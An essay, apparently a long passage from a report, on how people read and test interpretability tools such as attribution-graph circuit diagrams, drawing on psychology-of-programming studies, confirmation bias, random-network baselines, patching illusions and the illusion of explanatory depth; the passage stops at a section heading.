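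Green and Petre later assessed visual languages against a list of criteria for notations, using a program that calculates a rocket's path. According to the summary of their findings in It Will Never Work in Theory (2012), visual programs easily become incomprehensible once ideas are intertwined and place "severe demands on working memory". But visual languages also make abstraction easier, because a programmer can hide low-level details from view.

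Petre (1995), in *Why looking isn't always seeing*, concluded that the choice between text and pictures matters less than whether a representation supports the conventions experts expect. Reading a diagram is a skill that people have to learn. Blackwell, in *Correction: A Picture is Worth 84.1 Words*, mentions an extreme case from 1977. Bishop taught children in a non-Western culture and found that pictures helped them much less than expected, because they had trouble with conventions such as reading the panels of a comic strip from left to right.

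Circuit diagrams of neural networks are too new to have many settled conventions. In some of the diagrams in Ameisen and colleagues, for instance, a box's position corresponds to a word's position in the prompt only where a note indicates it. Readers used to diagrams where neighbouring boxes belong together could easily see meaning in a layout that has none.

### The match between notation and question

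In 1984, Gilmore and Green proposed the match-mismatch hypothesis. Every notation makes some information explicit, and readers have to work out the rest. According to the hypothesis, people do well on questions whose answers the notation makes explicit and badly on the others, so no notation is best for everything.

Conditional rules show how this works. The same rules for a water tank can start from the conditions or from the actions:

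| Starting from conditions | Starting from actions |
|---|---|
| If the tank is full: if the pump is on, sound the alarm; if the pump is off, show a green light. | Sound the alarm when the tank is full and the pump is on. |
| If the tank is not full: start the pump. | Show a green light when the tank is full and the pump is off. Start the pump when the tank is not full. |

Someone who knows that the tank is full and the pump is off can follow the left-hand version straight to the green light, while someone who hears the alarm and wants to know why can read the answer directly from the right-hand version. Either person could use the other version, but would have to search it or work backwards, which is trivial with three rules but not with fifty.

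LabView can express conditionals in both ways, so Green and Petre could relate their results to the hypothesis. In *Some Evidence for Graphical Readership, Paradigm Preference, and the Match-Mismatch Conjecture*, Chattratichart and Kuljis (2001) also report some evidence for it, from first-year students working with graphical programs. In *Cognitive Questions in Software Visualisation*, Petre, Blackwell and Green ask what sort of visualisation suits which information, uses and users, rather than whether pictures help.

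### When one plan is in several places

Any notation that shows a program piece by piece makes delocalised plans, whose code is spread across separate parts of the program, hard to see. Letovsky and Soloway gave six professional programmers a Fortran program of about 300 lines that managed a small database of names, addresses and phone numbers. The programmers had 90 minutes to add a command for restoring a record that the user had just deleted, and three of them finished.

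The program's existing routine for deleting a record included these two lines:

`STATUS(IREC) = "deleted"`

`IREC = 0`

The first line marks the record as deleted. The second visibly puzzled four of the six programmers. The documentation explained that `IREC` holds the position of the current record in the database, or 0 if no such record exists. But the line's real purpose depended on code in another part of the program:

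1. Each command begins by searching the database for the person the user has named.
2. To save time, the search routine first checks whether the previous command was about the same person. If so, it reuses the position stored in `IREC` and skips the search.
3. After a deletion, this shortcut would lead the next command to a deleted record. Setting `IREC` to 0 prevents that.

One experienced programmer immediately explained the line from the documentation. He reasoned that the record was gone, so the variable should indicate that there was no record. His explanation fitted everything in front of him, but it was wrong, so his version of the program searched the database unnecessarily whenever someone restored a record immediately after deleting it. Another programmer was very confused by the line, so he followed the variable through the code until he found out what it did.

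Readers also overlooked code that did nothing. One line in the shortcut copied an old value of `IREC` back into `IREC`, which hadn't changed in the meantime. None of the programmers who studied the program in detail noticed this. Letovsky and Soloway think readers assume every piece of code does something essential.

They think programmers accept an unchecked assumption when it seems plausible, when checking it looks like a lot of work, and when little seems to depend on it. They recommend documenting each plan separately, stating its goal and pointing to all the lines that carry it out. They had not yet tested whether this documentation would prevent such mistakes.

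A circuit diagram brings together features from different layers and positions in the prompt and shows what they do jointly, which is roughly what Letovsky and Soloway wanted documentation to do for a program. This is a good reason to draw one, but someone has to decide what to include.

### From a graph to a diagram

Software calculates the arrows of an attribution graph, but people make decisions at every stage between the model and the finished diagram:

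| Stage | What the software does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Building the stand-in | Learns features that imitate part of the model | Its design and size |
| Computing the graph | Calculates the arrows for one prompt | Which prompt to use and which output word to explain |
| Pruning | Ranks nodes and arrows by influence | How much to keep |
| Labelling | Collects examples and sometimes suggests a label | What to call each feature |
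| Grouping | Combines the arrows between groups | Which features belong together |
| Drawing | Displays the selected groups | What to leave out |

The design of the stand-in alone can change the diagram considerably. Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer design, in which a feature can act directly on all later layers, with a layer-by-layer design, which has separate features for each layer. They gave both the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". The layer-by-layer design produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer design collapsed into features in the first layer. The average path from prompt to output was 3.7 steps long with the layer-by-layer design and 2.3 with the cross-layer design.

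The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can't show the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, as the longer one does. If the model works that way, the shorter graph is less faithful.

For pruning, the software estimates how much each node influences the output along all possible paths. It first converts the arrows arriving at each node into shares that add up to 1, ignoring whether they strengthen or weaken the node. It then multiplies the shares along each path. Suppose "Dallas" provides half of the input to "Texas", "Texas" provides 40 percent of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" provides half of the input to the output. The influence of "Dallas" along this path is

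0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

If "Dallas" also directly provides 5 percent of the output's input, its total influence is 0.15. The software ranks the nodes by total influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for a chosen share of all influence, 80 percent by default. It prunes the arrows similarly, with a threshold of 98 percent.

Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds "arbitrary". They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret. For a prompt about an organisation's acronym, the threshold for nodes had this effect:

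| Share of influence to keep | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures the share of the input to the most important nodes that the remaining features account for. Someone who sees 27 nodes will probably think the mechanism is much simpler than someone who sees 236 would, although both are looking at the same computation.

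People then label the features by hand, which Ameisen and colleagues found more reliable than automatic labelling, and sort them into groups. In one of their examples, the model has to give the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so the three features go into one group.

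Features can also belong together because they have similar effects or connections. Ameisen and colleagues choose between these criteria "depending on the facet which is important for the claim we are making". They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. The boxes in a diagram therefore partly reflect what its makers already believed about the mechanism. Experiments on the model can test that belief afterwards, but a reader can't tell from the boxes alone how much of it came from the data.

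The last step removes still more, and the finished diagrams often leave out necessary but "boring" features, such as those that indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic. For that reason, Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain. The scores in the table apply to the pruned graph, not to the few boxes that most readers see.

### How long reading takes

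Lindsey and colleagues write that, when the method works, "a trained eye" can spot key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes. The overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, though checking it can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a higher estimate of a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. Both estimates are much shorter than the several days that another researcher spent annotating the Dallas graph by hand.

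All these figures are estimates by people who use the graphs in their research. They cover the time it took to reach an explanation, but Lindsey and colleagues found no satisfying explanation for most of the prompts they tried. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure whether their groups make sense to other people, and left readers to judge that.

The estimates also depend on training and on the display. Lindsey and colleagues describe the graph data as "not particularly useful on its own" and consider their interactive interface one of their most important contributions. They also warn that it takes time to master. If Petre is right about diagrams, newcomers will be slower and miss things that the interface's makers see immediately.

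Two months after publishing the method, Anthropic released software for other researchers (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The software computes graphs for popular models with public parameters, and people can explore the graphs on the website Neuronpedia. According to the PyPI page for the software library *circuit-tracer*, users view and annotate graphs in the same interface as the original papers. They can also set features to any value and see how the output changes.

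This makes checking less work, which Letovsky and Soloway would consider the most important improvement. The diagram itself is no easier to read, and users still have to interpret and annotate it.

### What a circuit diagram leaves hidden

If the match-mismatch hypothesis holds for circuit diagrams, they should make some questions easier to answer than others. An attribution graph starts from one output word and traces its causes backwards, so it is well suited to questions such as what contributed to "Austin" and whether anything came between "Dallas" and "Austin". A list of active features would contain the same labels, but readers would have to guess the connections. The experiments on programmers are only suggestive about whether people answer such questions better with a diagram.

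Questions about why something did not happen are much harder to answer from a graph, as they were with the Whyline debugging tool. By default, an attribution graph shows only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model invents an answer, part of the explanation is therefore that the "can't answer" features are inactive, so they are missing from the graph.

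Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". They had to suspect that familiarity mattered before they could choose the prompts to compare, so at this step the user needs a hypothesis even though the display is supposed to suggest hypotheses.

Graphs made with the 2025 method also can't explain attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one word's position to another, because the method takes the model's attention on a given prompt as fixed. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". To do this, it has to match the second "Aunt" with the first. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the output, but not how the model made that match.

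Similarly, when the model correctly chose option B in a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer back to the letter B but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

A reader could also draw a false conclusion from what a graph leaves out. In the acronym example, the graph shows the word "National" having hardly any influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word contributes mainly through attention, in a way the graph doesn't show. A reader who didn't know about this limitation would have no reason to doubt that the word has almost no effect.

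Other gaps are easier to notice. Where the stand-in fails to reproduce the model's activity, the graph has an error node, with arrows going out but none coming in. In one test, the model refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious software. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled text were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from, but the gap was obvious from the graph.

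### What grouping does to a mechanism spread over many features

Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promotes "during" does so only in some contexts, so a user who examined only one could mistake it for something much more specialised, like the programmer who explained `IREC = 0` from the lines around it. Putting these features into a box labelled "say 'during'" makes their common purpose visible.

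Boxes with the same label can contain different features on different prompts, so two diagrams may look identical even though their mechanisms overlap only partly. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping features into boxes makes it hard to study whether a mechanism generalises.

Grouping also averages the arrows. To calculate the arrow from one group to another, the software finds how much of each receiving feature's input comes from the sending group, and takes a weighted average. Suppose that a group contains two features with equal weight. If one gets 60 percent of its input from "Dallas" and the other gets none, the arrow from "Dallas" to the group is

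(60% + 0%) / 2 = 30%

The arrow would be the same if both features got 30 percent, so a reader can't distinguish the two cases from the diagram. In the first case, something other than "Dallas" is driving half of the group, and a user who suppressed "Dallas" would see one feature respond strongly and the other not respond directly.

Some features in a group may also fit its label better than others. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example responds to texts about law and government in Texas. The group for Michael Jordan includes features for other celebrities, and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Ameisen and colleagues included it because of its role on that prompt. A reader of the interactive version can point at a box and look through the examples for each feature inside, but a printed figure shows only the label "Michael Jordan".

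## How hypotheses are tested, and how confirmation bias enters

Once someone has a hypothesis about a program or a network, they still have to find out whether it is right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and favour evidence that fits a hypothesis already held. The term covers at least three habits. Suppose a programmer believes that a program crashes whenever a file is empty:

- **Choosing positive tests.** The programmer tries one empty file after another and never a full one. A positive test is a test on a case where the hypothesis predicts that the effect will appear.
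- **Reading ambiguous evidence as support.** The program crashes on a file that is empty and also has a strange name, and the programmer counts this in favour of the hypothesis.
- **Keeping a refuted idea.** The program handles an empty file without trouble, and the programmer decides that something must have been wrong with the test.

Positive tests are often sensible, but the other two habits usually mislead people. The remedies also differ, since a tool that suggests a better test can't make anyone accept the result.

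### When positive tests make sense

Peter Wason showed in 1960 that positive tests can mislead. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and be told each time that they fitted. But the rule was that the numbers had to increase, and testing only sets that matched the guess could not reveal that.

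Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that the trouble comes from how the guess and the truth overlap in Wason's task. In many other situations, a positive test is the quickest way to discover a mistake. Suppose that a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 texts. Its label also fits 100 texts, but only 50 of them are texts that activate the feature. The chance that a single test exposes the mistake is

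positive test (a text that fits the label): 50 / 100 = 50%

negative test (a text that doesn't fit): 50 / 9,900 ≈ 0.5%

Sparse autoencoder features are mostly inactive, so users are often right to test a label by typing in texts that fit it. A user who instead picks texts at random from those outside the label would need about 200 tests, on average, to find one that activates the feature.

Positive tests work well when a label is too broad. If a feature responds only to penalty kicks but is labelled "football", many texts that fit the label will leave it inactive. Positive tests fail when the label is too narrow, as in Wason's task. If a feature responds to all formal writing but is labelled "legal text", every legal text will activate it. To find this mistake, the user has to test texts that fall just outside the label, such as a formal letter that has nothing to do with law.

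### Testers who try to show that a program works

A software tester's hypothesis is usually that the program does what its specification requires. If a program should accept ages from 0 to 120, entering 35 is a positive test, while entering −4 or "forty" challenges the program. In two experiments with people of varying expertise, Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues found substantial evidence that testers prefer positive tests (*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, 1994). In the group's studies, testers ran about four times as many positive tests as tests that challenged the program.

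Writing four positive tests for every negative one isn't necessarily a mistake. Positive tests can also reveal faults, and a program that can't handle an age of 35 has a more serious fault than one that can't handle −4. But negative tests may be more valuable on average. In an experiment on test-driven development, where programmers write tests before the code, 29 percent of one group's tests were negative, yet these contributed 65 percent of the group's total score for test quality.

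More expert testers relied somewhat less on positive tests. More complete specifications reduced this reliance in only one of the two experiments, so it is uncertain whether they help. *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (1994), a follow-up by the same researchers, also considered whether the program contained errors. Testers' spoken comments showed that their hypotheses came largely from the specification. Skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one to test against.

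People seem to test what someone has written down. For a feature, that written description is the label, so users probably try mostly texts that fit the label. This is an inference from how software testers behave, and they at least know that their job is to find faults.

### Debuggers who hold on to a wrong cause

Debugging shows the other two habits more clearly, because the programmer already knows something is wrong. Vessey (1985), in *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, recorded 16 programmers at a government computer centre in Brisbane as they thought aloud. Each looked for one fault in a program that printed a sales report. The report should have shown each branch, salesperson and customer number only on the first line it applied to, but it repeated some numbers on the lines below. The program used flags to mark when a number had changed and needed printing, and it was missing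 a line to switch one of these flags off.

Nine programmers stated 19 hypotheses in total. Nine of these hypotheses were that the program failed to blank out the old line before printing the next one. The printout the programmers had in front of them contradicted this, because its first few lines were correct, and a program that never blanked the line would have repeated the numbers from the start. Only two of the 19 hypotheses named the right cause, and both came from the same person.

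Experts in Vessey's study were less committed to their first guesses than novices were, though their guesses were no better. Four of the eight novices were so sure of an early hypothesis that they failed to work out the program's structure or to check their repair. Three of the four also missed signs that they might be wrong. No expert got stuck this way. Experts averaged 15 minutes 40 seconds and novices 28 minutes 3 seconds. All five people who presented a wrong repair were novices.

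These differences result partly from how Vessey formed the groups. She sorted the programmers afterwards, from the same recordings, and counted them as novices if they kept returning to code they had already seen. Anyone who presented a wrong repair had to look at the code again, so stubborn programmers were likely to end up in that group. When managers sorted the same people, mainly by length of experience, the averages were much closer, at 20:24 and 23:19. The fastest programmer had been in the profession for two weeks. The study therefore shows clearly that some programmers hold on to a wrong idea despite the evidence, but it is weak evidence that experts don't.

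Programmers can also fail because they never think of an alternative explanation. *A Framework and Methodology for Studying the Causes of Errors in Software Systems* (LaToza, 2017) summarises a 2005 study by Ko and Myers, who watched four novice developers for 90 to 215 minutes each. When debugging went wrong, the developers had often thought of only one hypothesis about the cause, and it was incorrect. A person with a single hypothesis has nothing to compare it with, so almost any result that fits it will look like support.

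In a 2020 field study, Chattopadhyay and colleagues looked for cognitive biases in developers' everyday work. They linked about 70 percent of the actions that developers later reversed to at least one bias. That figure covers many biases besides confirmation bias, and it depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as biased. Decisions are also easier to call biased once they have turned out badly.

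Programmers get frequent chances to notice a mistake. Alaboudi and LaToza (2023), in *What constitutes debugging?*, analysed videos of 11 professionals working on open-source projects. The professionals spent 29 percent of their debugging time testing the program, and they usually switched activities within a minute. The median time to fix a fault they had just introduced or triggered was three minutes. Someone with a wrong idea about a feature inside a model can go much longer without seeing anything that contradicts it.

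The most promising remedy for confirmation bias in the software studies is to give people a rival explanation. In a 2020 experiment, Alaboudi and LaToza offered participants two hypotheses for each fault, but the hypotheses came with advice, so we can't tell how much the rival hypothesis itself helped.

### Ten successes against one failure

An invented example shows how little a long run of successes can be worth. A user is trying to decide between two labels for a feature, "legal text" and "formal text", which seem equally likely at first. The user knows how often the feature should be active under each label:

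| Test | Chance of activity if "legal" is right | Chance of activity if "formal" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Formal text that isn't legal | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Bayes' rule gives the odds after each test:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if "legal" is right) / (chance of the result if "formal" is right)

The user tries ten independent legal texts, and the feature is active on all of them. The odds in favour of "legal" are now

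1 × (0.95 / 0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 1.72

which is a probability of 1.72 / 2.72, or about 0.63. Ten successes in a row have barely moved the user from an even chance.

Now suppose that the user had instead tried a single formal text that isn't legal, such as a wedding invitation, and the feature had stayed inactive. The chance of inactivity is 0.95 under "legal" and 0.10 under "formal", so the odds are

1 × 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5

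and the probability of "legal" is 9.5 / 10.5, or about 0.90. The user would need 42 successful tests on legal texts to learn as much. If the feature had been active on the invitation, the probability of "legal" would have dropped to about 0.05.

The user who ran ten positive tests may not have been irrational. Each success is evidence for "legal", but very weak evidence, because the same result would be nearly as likely under "formal". It would be a mistake to feel ten times as sure after ten successes. In practice the tests would be even weaker evidence, since ten clauses from similar contracts are not independent.

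The software chose the strongest examples in a feature display because the feature was active on them, so that activity can't support either label. Even a list of only legal texts may not help decide between the labels. If the software drew the list from a collection of mostly court rulings and internet chat, both labels would predict a list of court rulings.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case where the choice of label matters more. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as masculine, and in its training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that makes the translation masculine could be detecting doctors or men, and every example in the data fits both labels. If it detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from a profession, which may be an unwanted bias, whereas detecting men would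 not be a problem. To tell which it detects, someone has to try sentences unlike the training data, about a female doctor or a man with another job.

### Plausible findings from untrained networks

Interpretability tools make it easy to find something that fits a hypothesis. If a user compares a concept with 1,000 unrelated features and accepts any match that would occur by chance 5 percent of the time, about 50 features will pass, and a user who wanted to find the concept can choose among them.

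A famous example of this problem comes from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They analysed the scans with methods that were standard at the time, deliberately without correcting for the number of comparisons, and found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the pictures.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a more serious form. The equivalent of the salmon is a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing. Sanity checks had already shown that some attribution methods can produce plausible explanations of such a network, and the paper lists similar results for sparse autoencoders and for methods that search for circuits.

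The paper's own experiments use probes. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property, such as whether a film review is positive, from a network's internal activity. Researchers usually compare a probe's accuracy with guessing. The experiments also compared it with probes on 100 randomised versions of the same network:

| What the probe predicted | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
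|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer was better | No layer was distinguishably better |
| Part of speech (BERT) | Layers were generally better | Only the middle layers were better |
| Where a place is (Pythia-160m) | Better even before the first layer | The final layers were better |

A probe can do well on a random network because the network's activity still depends on the words it receives. "Wonderful" and "awful" produce different activity even if the network has learned nothing about either, and the probe can learn which pattern goes with which kind of review. That information was already in the text, so better-than-chance accuracy is only weak evidence of what the network has learned to compute.

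To turn the comparison into a test, the paper counts how many random networks do at least as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (number of random networks + 1)

Suppose a probe on the trained network is right 80 percent of the time, and probes on 30 of 100 random networks are at least as accurate. Then p = 31 / 101, or about 0.31, so the result gives little reason to think training mattered. If none of the random networks did as well, p would be 1 / 101, or about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, provided none of them does as well as the trained one.

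If a result fails this test, the experiment can't separate what the trained network learned from what was already in its input, though the network may still contain the information. Some results do pass. On place names, the trained network's final layers clearly did better than random ones.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Researchers often answer doubts about probes by intervening on the network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a successful intervention can still mislead. They studied a version of activation patching that replaces only the activity along one chosen direction and leaves the rest alone:

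new activity = old activity + (amount along the direction in the other run − amount in this run) × direction

Their simplest example is a tiny network whose output always equals its input. Of its three internal units, the first and third receive the input, and the second is always zero. The output is 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third, so only the third unit carries the input to the output.

Now patch from a run with the input 5 into a run with the input 1, along the diagonal direction halfway between the first and second units:

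| | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 |

The output becomes 5, as it would if the direction carried the input to the output. But the first unit has no influence on the output, and the second never changes in normal use. The patch transferred part of a difference in the first unit to the second, changing the output through a route that the network doesn't otherwise use. A user who predicted the change to 5 would be right but could draw the wrong conclusion about how the network works.

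Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. In the prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off just before the name of the person to whom John gives some milk. The model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that it uses the order in which the two names first appear. Makelov and colleagues had software search for a direction that carries this information, once in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute little, and once in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then measured how far a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name:

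| What they patched | Little-used layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

A value above 100 percent means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average. The disconnected part of a direction is the part that doesn't affect later components relevant to the task. If the network uses the direction, removing this part should make little difference. That was true in the residual stream, but in the other layer most of the effect disappeared. Patching that whole layer even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a strong effect after replacing the layer's parameters with random numbers, so the layer's training can't explain why such patches work.

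Someone who looked only at the first row would take its 46.7 percent as good support. That is why Makelov and colleagues recommend checking more than the effect on the output, and searching in places like the residual stream, through which all the relevant information has to pass.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that these patches are illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that under Makelov and colleagues' definition, even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. Makelov and colleagues had themselves conceded that if the tiny network is described with different axes, the "illusory" direction becomes the faithful one. They also couldn't strictly rule out that the little-used layer contains two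 meaningful signals that normally cancel out, although they thought it unlikely.

The problem in this dispute arises when software searches for any direction that changes the output, because the search can find an unused route as easily as a used one. That doesn't undermine all patching. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues swapped features learned by software trained to imitate the model, so their experiment should be less prone to this problem. Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, a successful patch shows that a change can affect the output, but doesn't show that the network normally works that way.

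Failed interventions are also ambiguous. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that when researchers disable part of a language model, later parts can partly compensate, so a component may matter even though removing it changes little. Researchers can therefore reasonably keep a hypothesis after one failed test, but compensation is also a convenient excuse for those who don't want to give it up.

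### Making a claim that can fail

Proposals for avoiding these mistakes mostly recommend four habits. The easiest is to run the same analysis on a randomised network. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, this needs no retraining, and some variants, such as randomising only one part of the network, take very little computing time.

A random baseline doesn't show which of two explanations is right if both fit the trained network, so researchers also need rival hypotheses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A common way to test a circuit is to switch off everything outside it and check whether the output stays the same. Someone who believes that only A matters can switch off B, and the network still gives the right answer every time. The same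 test supports the belief that only B matters equally well, because the network also gives the right answer every time with A switched off.

The person needs a different intervention, because repeating either test would not help. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which would not happen if only B mattered. The same test on B rules out the explanation that only A matters. Both explanations had passed a causal test perfectly, and the person had to consider both to see that the test couldn't distinguish them. In a large network, finding an intervention that distinguishes competing explanations may be the hardest part.

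Hu and colleagues similarly distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. They borrow an example from research on zebra finches. When researchers suddenly silence a region of the bird's brain, its singing is disrupted immediately, but when they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers its song. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the region produces the song, when in fact the sudden silencing had disturbed other regions downstream. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state what operation a component performs and to work out what else should change, and what should stay the same, if that claim is right.

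Predictions test a hypothesis more strictly when they concern cases that weren't used to form it. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about how a network works should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They cite a feature for refusing requests, which researchers had found in chat-formatted text but which didn't carry over to ordinary web text. Testing it only on more chats would not have revealed this failure.

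The last habit is to decide in advance what result would count as failure. The user with the legal feature could choose ten varied formal texts that aren't legal, and write down that the label "legal" is wrong if more than three activate the feature. With the invented probabilities, and if the tests are independent, this rule would reject a correct label about once in 1,000 times and keep a wrong one less than once in 100,000 times. Writing the rule down first also makes it harder to explain away the result, for example by deciding after five activations that those five texts were legal after all.

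Applying these safeguards to every passing idea would be tiresome, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. The safeguards matter once someone wants to rely on an answer. They are proposals about method, and whether people who follow them understand networks better is a separate question. A display could make them easier to follow by offering texts that fall just outside a feature's label and asking the user for a second possible label before it shows the results.

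### Misleading methods and biased people

A method that finds patterns in a random network will mislead even an open-minded user. Bias is a separate source of error, because a biased user can misread the output of a sound method, as Vessey's novices misread an accurate printout. Random baselines deal with the misleading method, but they won't make a user run a test that might disprove a favourite hypothesis, or give that hypothesis up. The two problems can also make each other worse, since a method that always finds something will always give a biased user apparent support.

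The work on dead salmons and misleading patches is evidence about methods. It doesn't measure how interpretability researchers choose tests, read mixed results or respond to refutation, so it can't show that they are biased. The software studies make it plausible that they are, because testers and debuggers are technically trained people doing similar work. But we can't infer the size of any bias among interpretability researchers from the four-to-one ratio among software testers.

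Experimenters could measure confirmation bias with a task whose answer they already know. Researchers would work out what a feature responds to while the software recorded every text they tried. The experimenters could count positive tests, give everyone one result that fits two labels equally well, and later give them one that refutes the label they prefer. Measuring the three habits separately would show whether researchers who run many positive tests also tend to keep a label after it is refuted.

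A sceptic could reply that the field already corrects for bias, because researchers criticise each other's claims in public and many now test explanations by intervening on the network. Lee and colleagues agree that such causal approaches tend to produce more falsifiable claims than displays like heat maps. The argument over patching is a good example of public criticism. Atticus Geiger gave Makelov and colleagues feedback and helped write parts of their paper, which criticised the search method he had helped develop. Two months later, he co-authored the published reply.

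This is a good answer for prominent claims in published papers, though the same argument shows that causal tests need scrutiny too. It is much weaker for someone working alone in a feature browser who has to judge fifty labels in an afternoon, because nobody will write a reply to those judgements and the person may never find out which were wrong.

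## When people believe they understand, and how to check

People who judge features alone in a browser usually stop testing once a feature seems to make sense. Whether they stop at the right time depends on how well they judge their own understanding. People have illusory understanding when they believe they understand something better than a test shows they do. Psychologists have found this with everyday objects such as zips and can openers, and it is a particular risk with displays meant to make a model feel comprehensible.

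### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand everyday mechanisms. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
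3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, connecting the steps in a causal chain.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain something than they had before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely reason is that people rarely have to explain how a zip works, whereas someone who tries to name a capital city finds out at once whether they can.

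*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests another reason: people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Users of interpretability tools could easily make the same mistake. Someone who can make a model answer "Sacramento" by switching on its California features has learned to operate the model, and may feel they also know how it finds a state's capital.

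A fall in self-ratings doesn't show exactly what a person has misunderstood. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that self-ratings also fall after people explain an unrelated phenomenon. Some of the fall may therefore come from general caution rather than the discovery of a particular gap.

Expertise doesn't seem to remove the illusion, since researchers have found it in both novice and expert adults. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) notes that, on recent views, even scientists may not differ much from lay people in this respect. Nobody seems to have run the procedure on interpretability researchers, who could rate their understanding of a circuit, explain it step by step, and rate it again.

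Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested the illusion with explanations of AI in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*. They observed 40 people in moderated sessions and another 107 online, none with a technical background. The participants saw explanations of single predictions made with SHAP, a method that gives each input a share of the credit for a model's prediction, and tried to work out from them how the model behaved in general. After the researchers examined their understanding, participants felt they understood the model less well. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), the researchers examined it by asking people to apply what they had understood.

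People may learn from explanations even when their reported understanding drops like this. In *Better Together?* (2024), a study of novices discussing an AI system, participants rated their understanding relative to the information available to them. The explanations revealed gaps in their understanding, and participants filled some of them but realised that they couldn't look at everything. A user given a graph of several hundred nodes might well report understanding less than someone who has seen only the prompt and the answer.

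A designer who collects only self-ratings can miss a real gain in understanding. *Better Together?* cites earlier work in which explanations that showed a model's inner workings raised measured understanding but lowered self-rated understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* also reports that such explanations raised measured understanding, but it reports no significant effect on self-ratings.

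Novices may be more likely to make the opposite mistake. A later survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), cites a study in which people new to AI gained less from explanations than experts did, but were more likely to be satisfied without good reason.

### Measuring whether someone has understood code

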